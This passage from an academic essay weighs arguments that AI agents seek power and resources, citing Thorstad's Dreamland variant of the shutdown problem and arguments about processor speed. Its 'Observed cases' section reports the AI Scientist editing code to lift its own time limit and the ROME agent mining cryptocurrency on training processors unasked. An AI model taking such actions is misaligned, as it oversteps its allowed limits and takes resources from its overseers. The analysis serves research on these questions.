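"Almost any goal" is hard to make precise, because the result depends on which goals one counts and how. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows this with a variation on the shutdown problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most shuffled reward functions favour entering it. Yet a sensible agent would presumably care little which of these states it counts sheep in. If so, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states the modeller draws. Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them.

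Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the functions agents end up with are not a random sample. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

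Processor speed is an easier case because we can compare a faster processor with a slower one without counting goals. The faster processor can run every program the slower one could and, by waiting where necessary, produce the same actions at the same moments. So its best program is at least as good, provided that the processor is free and nothing else in the world responds to it. This argument is close to Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility, and it fails for similar reasons, such as a price, a delay or a rival who notices. It also shows only that the agent wouldn't lose by having the faster processor, not that it would try to get one.

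Thorstad separates these claims too. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent that buys a processor within its budget may not want to take someone else's. The price formula omits such concerns unless P includes everything else the agent cares about.

### Observed cases

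In 2024 the developers of the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to run machine-learning experiments and write them up, reported that when an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiment faster. The extra time would have gone to the experiment, not to the model's own deliberation. Programmers often respond to a time-out by raising the limit, and language models learn from a great deal of programmers' code. A learned response to an error message explains the edit at least as well as a judgement about what more computing was worth.

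ROME, a language-model agent trained to use software tools, used processors to mine cryptocurrency during training without being asked to, according to its developers. This looks like resource acquisition, although mining uses computing power to make money and leaves less computing power for the agent's own work. The developers' account doesn't establish that ROME wanted money or computing power. Training may simply have reinforced a wide range of actions with the tools it had.

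A controlled test could separate the two explanations by changing what the extra computing is worth. With the three rules and a price of 10, an agent that values a faster processor for its effects should buy it when 100 decisions remain and refuse when 20 remain. It should also refuse when the deadline always comes at 8 seconds, however many decisions remain. An agent with a habit of taking processors would take one every time. The test deadlines would have to differ from those in training, because an agent trained on the same deadlines could have learned from the rewards alone when to buy.
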